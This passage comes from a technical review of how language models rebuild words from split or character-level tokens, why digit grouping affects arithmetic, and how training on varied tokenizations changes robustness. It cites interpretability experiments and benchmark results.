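Most of the other likely answers are capitals too, including London, Nairobi and Helsinki. The model evidently still has the information that the question is about a capital city, but has lost most of the information about which country. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern of errors. "Paris" is still slightly ahead, and most of the alternatives are European, so some information about the country must get through, perhaps through positions after the word.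 The researchers chose this one question, but the same test would be easy to run on hundreds of countries. Blocking "capital" instead of "France" should leave answers related to France.

### Evidence from single layers

Busigin and Pinter provide the nearest independent evidence. They changed one layer at a time and used an unrelated word as a control. Their study isn't a replication, because they tested isolated words split into two to six pieces rather than whole questions split into single characters.

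This experiment again paired splits that Llama 2 rebuilds well, like [po, or], with splits it rebuilds badly, like [err, or]. After the bad splits, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact partner word, here "poor", in 3.5% of cases. Copying in the second layer's attention output from the good split raised this to 27.6%. Copying it from an unrelated split such as [ta, ble] gave only 3.9%, so the effect depends on the particular pieces, and the disturbance from the intervention does almost nothing by itself.

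They also set the output of one feed-forward layer at a time to zero. Doing this in the second layer reduced the average similarity between the rebuilt word and the intact one from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the first layer had about the same effect. From the fifth layer on, the similarity stayed above 0.93. The test covered only words split into two pieces. Still, the claim that early layers matter most is much more credible because each run changed a single layer, so the larger drops can't come from changing more layers at once.

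Most of the useful attention came from three of the second layer's heads, the units that each attend to the text separately. Copying the output of all three closed 39% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, compared with 53% for the whole layer's attention. Their output at the last piece has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's vector, so it is not the finished word.

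In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states of the middle pieces in a successful run with those from a failed run that had the same middle pieces but a different beginning. In five-token words, each middle piece mattered during a window of two or three layers, which started about one layer later for each successive position. Replacing all the middle pieces at once reduced the similarity at the end of the word by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. This was more than the sum of the separate reductions, so one piece can partly compensate for the loss of another.

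If single letters work the same way, the "a" in "gas" helps carry information about the "g" to the "s", and blocking in-group attention stops both this relay and the direct route from "g" to "s". Llama 2 takes about six layers to mostly rebuild a word split into six pieces, so blocking in-group attention in the first five layers should disrupt most of the process for words of ordinary length. No one has traced these relays through a ten-letter word, or through a sentence in which every word needs them.

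Busigin and Pinter also found that whether a split succeeds is largely determined early in the network. They looked for the direction in an early layer's hidden states that best separates successful from failed splits. For words inside Wikipedia sentences, this direction ranked a random success above a random failure 97% of the time. A direction fitted on isolated words still did so 91% of the time for words in sentences, so success at that depth depends mostly on the word's own pieces rather than on the sentence.

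Attention to other words may matter more when a word is misspelled. Tsuji and colleagues report that the attention heads most active in repairing typos attend broadly to the context instead of focusing on particular tokens, and that smaller models depend on these heads more than larger ones. They also report that the core of this repair happens in the middle layers. The network has less to guess when a word is spelled correctly but split into single letters, but context could still help later layers with the words that Yang and colleagues' models failed to recover in early layers.

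### Why Qwen does well with fewer recovered words

If recovery explains robustness, models that recover more should lose less. Gemma fits this pattern, with recovery scores near 96% and small losses, but Qwen and Llama don't. On ARC-Easy, Qwen recovers 53.8% of the tokens and loses 2.3 points, while Llama recovers 69.9% and loses 35.8.

Across question sets, Llama also doesn't consistently keep more of its margin above guessing where its recovery is higher. Its recovery is highest on ARC-Challenge, at 71.2%, but it keeps only about 34% of its margin there, the smallest share for any of the sets. On CommonsenseQA, it recovers 55.9% and keeps about 38%.

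Timing might explain part of the difference. Llama recovers most of its tokens late, perhaps after the layers that would have used them to understand the question. This fits the subtraction results, in which removing words from Llama's late layers did little harm. Across their seven models, Yang and colleagues found that recovery in the early layers correlates strongly with robustness within a family. But the comparison within families rests on only three Qwen models and two Gemmas, and the larger models in each family are better at most things.

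The measurement may cause some of the problem. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes that this kind of decoding can be brittle for some models and that an improved version learns a correction before comparing the vectors. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the results can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because models are not trained to have their intermediate hidden states read this way. Both papers decode with output vectors. Input vectors should suit the early layers better, since hidden states there are still close to the input, but the fit may worsen with depth at a different rate in each model.

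A score of 54% for Qwen may mean that the network rebuilds about half the words, or that it rebuilds nearly all of them but stores many in a form that doesn't match the input vectors. Busigin and Pinter mention the same limit in their own work. A network could represent a split word differently from the intact word and still use it correctly, and their measure would count that as a partial failure. Qwen may also do more of its work directly with letters, but no one has tested this by removing the letters' own directions.

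Kaplan and colleagues split single words into two to five pieces and found roughly the same pattern in Mistral-7B as in Llama 2. But when Yang and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Mistral on ARC-Easy questions split into single characters, it scored no better than guessing. The two Mistral versions may differ in more than instruction tuning, but a model that can recover one split word surrounded by normal text evidently can't always read a whole question split into characters.

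Comparing individual questions within a model would avoid most of these problems, because the model and the decoding method would stay the same. If Qwen recovers the important words in one question but misses them in another of similar difficulty, it should answer the first correctly more often. If this pattern holds within each model, Qwen's low overall score is probably a fault of the measure. If it doesn't, word recovery explains much less of the robustness than Yang and colleagues suggest.

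## Where other tokenizations help, at inference and in training

A network that receives single characters has to rebuild the words before it can use them, and on most tasks this only lowers accuracy. But some questions are about the letters or digits themselves, which canonical tokens hide. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks and tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them without extra training. They gave the model each question both in canonical tokens and in a tokenization chosen to suit the task.

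| Task | Questions | Canonical (%) | Alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 1,001 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words for an acronym | 3,594 | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing a description of some code | 4,800 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding or subtracting ten-digit numbers | 1,000 | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The alternative tokenization for the arithmetic task groups digits in threes from the right. The other three tasks use character-level tokenization. With this many questions, all four gains are too large to be due to chance.

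### Letters, acronyms and code

In the counting task, each word was a single token of five to ten characters, and the model had to count how many times its most common letter appeared. Splitting the word into letters gives each one its own position in the input, so the model no longer has to recall how the token is spelled. With the words split, the model still got 26.5% of the answers wrong. Having to recall the spelling therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the original mistakes, and most of the rest probably come from the counting.

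In the acronym task, the model received five random letters, such as "isman", and had to list words with those initials. The benefit of separate letters is again easy to understand, because each letter is the initial of one word in the answer.

The code result is harder to explain. The model read a piece of code and chose one of four descriptions, such as "Program to check if a matrix is symmetric". Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling, but it isn't obvious why spelling should matter so much for this task. On MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, the same model scored 24 points lower with character-level input.

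Part of the gain might come from Llama following the reply format more often. The smallest Qwen3 model that Ghosh and Jyothi tested often failed to reply with a single letter, and it also scored higher on re-tokenized multiple-choice questions. If Llama broke the format more often with canonical code, re-tokenizing could raise its score without improving its understanding. Counting the invalid replies under each tokenization would show whether it did. Running the same questions with random tokenization would show whether the model needs single characters or just benefits from a longer input.

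Character-level input doesn't improve every spelling task, either. CUTE, one of the 20 general benchmarks, asks models to manipulate letters, words and sentences. Llama's score on it fell from 68.0% to 52.7%, and Qwen and OLMo also did worse. Some CUTE questions are about whole words, where seeing the letters doesn't help, but the drop shows that "string manipulation" is too broad a name for the tasks that improve.

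Llama did worse with character-level input on 19 of the 20 general benchmarks, so re-tokenizing every question would do much more harm than good. Anyone using this method would have to know in advance which questions to re-tokenize. Zheng and colleagues leave finding the best tokenization automatically to future work. They ran the four tasks on only one model.

### Grouping digits from the right

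The largest gain was in arithmetic. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas people place commas by counting from the right. The table shows both groupings for a sum from the paper's dataset.

| Number | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 8492079913 | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| 4877278482 | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
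| Sum: 13369358395 | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

With groups from the right, the last token always holds the ones, tens and hundreds, the token before it holds the thousands, and so on. The sum can then proceed one token at a time:

- 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the last group is 395, with 1 to carry.
- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358.
- 492 + 877 = 1,369, so the group is 369, with 1 to carry.
- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

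Groups formed from the left don't line up like this. The first token of each ten-digit number is in units of ten million, but the sum has eleven digits, so its first token is in units of a hundred million. Adding the first groups gives 849 + 487 = 1,336. The model has to write 133 as the first token and start the next with 6, and every later token of the answer combines digits from two groups.

Groups from the left would also line up if the sum had only ten digits, but about 60% of sums of two random ten-digit numbers have eleven.

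The idea comes from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Singh and Strouse could send the models only text, not token IDs, so they forced the grouping by adding a comma after every third digit from the right. On 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

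Commas might help for reasons other than grouping. Numbers with commas are common in training text, and the extra tokens give the model more computation steps. Singh and Strouse tested the first explanation by replacing the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or "#", which worked about as well. They tested the second by adding separators to digits grouped from the left, or extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, and neither produced the gain.

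The pattern of mistakes is also good evidence that alignment matters. When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings. When the answer was longer, its accuracy with groups from the left fell to 8.25%. In nearly all wrong answers to these sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit has to move into the next token, like the 6 in the example above. The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy, although more carries make addition harder for people.

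Adding commas changes the text, so Singh and Strouse compared the canonical tokenizations of two different texts. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama the regrouped tokens directly without changing the text, which is a cleaner test of tokenization.

Their explanation is incomplete because the grouping of the answer also matters. If Llama answered in canonical tokens, as models usually do, its digits would be grouped from the left and would not line up with the regrouped question. When Singh and Strouse prompted GPT-3.5 to answer with this mismatch, its accuracy fell as it followed the requested format more closely. So either Llama copied the question's grouping or the gain of 33.7 points has some other cause, and the tokens of its answers would show which.

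People without access to the tokens can get most of the benefit by prompting the model to rewrite the problem. Singh and Strouse used examples to prompt GPT-3.5 to repeat each problem with commas before solving it, and it did nearly as well as when the commas were already there. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so the question seems to need aligned groups too.

### Newer models and tokenizers

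The advantage of grouping digits from the right shrank between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. In 2024, Singh and Strouse suggested that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward tokenization, assuming that GPT-4 Turbo is a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so this is only a guess.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 still groups digits from the left. They asked several models to add pairs of numbers of every length from one to 100 digits, with 100 problems per length. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate, particularly for longer numbers, when the length was a multiple of three. At those lengths, grouping from the left or the right gives the same tokens, so the result is consistent with grouping from the left still causing mistakes.

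However, numbers of those lengths also have no short token left over at the end, which might make them easier. Regrouping numbers of other lengths from the right would separate the two explanations, since the short token would come first but the groups would line up. Bie and colleagues did not test this. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Some developers avoid the problem by leaving multi-digit tokens out of the vocabulary, so each digit is its own token and a number has only one tokenization. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the models that do this, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

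Tokenizing numbers as single digits doesn't prevent misalignment, though. In tests by Bie and colleagues, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes came from adding the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways, usually by one digit. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 made this kind of mistake, the shift was most often three digits. The researchers attribute the difference to how the models tokenize digits. A model that reads single digits still has to work out each digit's position, and it can get this wrong in a long number.

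Other developers have built grouping from the right into the tokenizer, so the useful tokenization is already the canonical one. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe an open model whose tokenizer splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, and cite Singh and Strouse's work as the reason.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, also treats grouping digits in threes from the right as ideal. It compares a tokenizer's cuts with that grouping. A ten-digit number should be cut after digits 1, 4 and 7, but Llama 3.1 cuts it after digits 3, 6 and 9, so none of its cuts match. For a nine-digit number, all of its cuts match.

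Newer tokenizers have made regrouping digits unnecessary for some models, but it probably still helps at least some of those that group digits from the left. A calculator is more practical. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at addition when it could run code, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the code or from copying the result wrongly.

### Varied tokenizations in training

Training can also use several tokenizations of the same text. *Subword Regularization* introduced this for translation systems, using a unigram tokenizer's scores to sample a new tokenization each time a sentence came up. BPE-dropout later applied the idea to byte-pair encoding.

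One aim of training on non-canonical tokenizations is to teach the model more about spelling. If "example" is sometimes split into [exam, ple], the model can learn that the tokens "example", "exam" and "ple" are related. Another aim is to make the model less sensitive to how text is split. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that this matters when developers change a tokenizer after pretraining. For instance, if developers remove rarely used tokens to save memory, the model receives the words those tokens stood for in smaller pieces.

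StochasTok (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work with any tokenizer. It first tokenizes the text as usual. It then picks a token at random and replaces it with two tokens that together spell the same string, if the vocabulary contains such a pair. The number of attempts is p times the number of canonical tokens. With the default p = 0.1, a text of 1,000 tokens gets 100 attempts, so it grows by at most 10%. An attempt that picks a single-character token changes nothing.

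A small example shows the sampling bias that Steger and colleagues criticise. If a vocabulary contains the token "cart", its four letters, and "ca", "ar", "car" and "art", but not "rt", the word can be cut into three pieces in two ways, [c, ar, t] and [ca, r, t].

StochasTok first splits "cart" into [c, art] or [car, t], with equal chances. [c, art] can only become [c, ar, t], while [car, t] can become either [c, ar, t] or [ca, r, t], again with equal chances. If both splits succeed, [c, ar, t] comes up 1/2 + 1/4 = 75% of the time and [ca, r, t] 25%. A uniform sampler would produce each 50% of the time.

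### What small models learn from random splits

Sims and colleagues pretrained three versions of a 50-million-parameter model, one with ordinary tokenization, one with BPE-dropout and one with StochasTok. They then fine-tuned each version on questions such as which of four words has the most n's or which is the shortest. All the fine-tuning used canonical tokens, so any difference between the versions had to come from pretraining.

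The StochasTok model quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy, while the ordinary model never came close. BPE-dropout gave a smaller improvement. The models did about equally well on general language benchmarks, so the random splits didn't seem to harm their other abilities. A 275-million-parameter model with a different architecture and training set showed a similar benefit.

This is stronger evidence that varied tokenization teaches spelling than the small gain Kaushal and Mahowald found in simple word vectors, because these models are transformers and the test measures what they can do with the information. Varied tokenization can also be introduced after ordinary training. Sims and colleagues took the ordinary 50-million-parameter model after 30,000 training steps and trained it for 2,000 more with StochasTok. It could then learn to answer the spelling questions almost perfectly, which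 it could not do after 2,000 more steps of ordinary training.

They also trained small models on addition, each on questions tokenized in one of four ways: canonically, with BPE-dropout, with StochasTok or in single characters. The character-level model soon solved nearly every problem given in single characters but almost none given any other way. The StochasTok model became nearly perfect on all four tokenizations, including the three it had not trained on.

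The advantage for spelling may not matter much in larger models. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of spelling questions, and it reached 94.0% even though its pretraining and fine-tuning used only canonical tokens, with no random splits.

### Random splits and robustness

However, the same Llama model was very sensitive to tokenization. When Steger and colleagues replaced the canonical tokenizations of the test questions with ones drawn uniformly from all possible tokenizations, accuracy fell by 29.8%, according to the paper's abstract. The figure in the results table seems to be in percentage points, which would leave an accuracy of about 64%.

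They then fine-tuned the model again with varied tokenizations from several samplers. Two of the samplers, StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K, remove the bias in the "cart" example. StochasTok-Uni splits each canonical token separately, while Uniform-K draws from tokenizations of the whole text. The table's second column gives the number of splits per canonical token during fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, canonical (%) | Change with random tokenization |
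|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

Splitting one token in ten removed more than half of the loss, and one split for every two tokens removed nearly all of it. Accuracy on canonical questions hardly changed. Splitting makes the training text longer, but the finished model takes no more compute to run.

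Steger and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling is better for robustness. At 0.1 splits per token, training with their samplers leaves a smaller loss than training with StochasTok. But the test tokenizations were also drawn uniformly, and from the whole text, so Uniform-K's training data most resembled the test data. At 0.5 splits per token, the difference between the samplers disappears. For random tokenizations, the amount of splitting therefore seems to matter more than the exact sampler.

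Varied pretraining alone was much less effective at making models robust. A 50-million-parameter model pretrained with StochasTok and then fine-tuned on canonical tokens did better than an ordinary model at every level of splitting, but its accuracy still fell as the questions were split into more tokens. Its accuracy was much more stable when the fine-tuning also used StochasTok. The canonical fine-tuning may have taught the model to rely on the usual tokens for this task, but the small number of splits in pretraining could also explain the drop.

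Re-tokenizing the examples in the prompt also helped, without any training, and it helped more on spelling questions than on general benchmarks. With canonical examples, splitting the tokens in the final spelling question lowered the eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 83.8% to 72.3%. When each token in the examples was split once, the score fell about half as much, from 86.4% to 80.7%.

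The examples also improved the score on canonical questions by 2.6 points. This gain can't come from robustness to unusual tokenizations, because those questions had their usual tokens. Splitting the examples may have made the model focus on the letters, which the questions were about.

The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a production model, randomly split punctuation tokens during training. Zheng and colleagues explain that this was meant to help the model cope with prompts that end partway through a token. If the vocabulary has a single token for "()", a model trained without this splitting rarely sees "(" followed by a separate ")". When a prompt ends with "(", the model may then give ")" too little probability. According to Zheng and colleagues, the developers didn't report a comparison without the splitting, so its use in DeepSeek-V3 shows that the method is practical but not that it helped.

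### More variety or just more training

Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether training on varied tokenizations also works for general questions and across languages. They fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English science questions from ARC and tested it on translations of ARC. The model's scores before fine-tuning match Qwen3-8B's in their main experiment.

They repeated each training question up to 30 times. In some runs, every copy was canonical. In others, labelled "varied" in the table, each set of ten copies contained one canonical version, one character-level version and eight random ones, with length ratios spread between 1 and 3. The last column shows the percentage by which random tokenization lowers the canonical score.

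| Fine-tuning data | Canonical (%) | Random (%) | Character-level (%) | Loss with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5% |
| 1 canonical copy | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 9.0% |
| 10 canonical copies | 81.1 | 73.6 | 67.7 | 9.4% |
| 10 varied copies | 81.1 | 73.8 | 68.0 | 9.1% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6% |

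Compared with no fine-tuning, training on ten identical canonical copies of each question raised accuracy with random tokenization by 1.8 points, and training on ten copies with varied tokenizations raised it by 2.0. Repetition therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the gain, and the remaining 0.2 points could easily be chance. The paper presents the improvement from one canonical copy to ten as evidence for training on several tokenizations, but those copies are identical, so the improvement must come from training more on the same questions.

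Variety matters more with 30 copies. Canonical copies raised accuracy with random tokenization by 1.9 points, and varied copies raised it by 3.0, so repetition explains a little under two thirds of the 3.0-point gain. Canonical copies stopped helping after ten, while varied copies continued to bring small improvements. This is a reasonable result for data augmentation, which aims to get more out of a small set of examples.

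Fine-tuning did little for robustness. The model became better at the questions in every tokenization, but the gap between canonical and random tokenization did not shrink. Random tokenization removed 8.5% of the score before fine-tuning and at least 8.6% after every version of it, including those not in the table. The loss is also nearly unchanged if the 25% expected from guessing is first subtracted from each score, at 12.2% without fine-tuning and 12.3% with 30 varied copies. For character-level input, the loss without this subtraction fell only from 16.0% to 15.5%.

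Varied tokenizations seem to keep fine-tuning from making the model more sensitive to how text is tokenized. With 30 canonical copies the loss rose to 9.4%, while with varied copies it stayed about the same. This fits the argument Steger and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning on canonical text makes a model depend more on its usual tokens.

The contrast with the Llama model, where varied fine-tuning removed nearly all of the loss, probably has several causes. Steger and colleagues used 10,000 training questions with ten random tokenizations each, and their test questions came from the same few types. A model can learn to handle split words in a question like "Which word has the most n's?" without getting better at reading split text in general. Ghosh and Jyothi used about a ninth as many questions, and their tests covered a wide range of scientific vocabulary in languages absent from the fine-tuning.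 Their model also lost much less before fine-tuning, so there was less to recover.

Steger and colleagues recommend that developers generally fine-tune with varied tokenizations. Their results support this for tasks similar to the training data, and the downside is small. It is much less certain that this also makes a model better at reading unfamiliar re-tokenized text. A better test than either of these experiments would be to fine-tune on a large, varied set of instructions and compare the result with fine-tuning on the same number of canonical copies.
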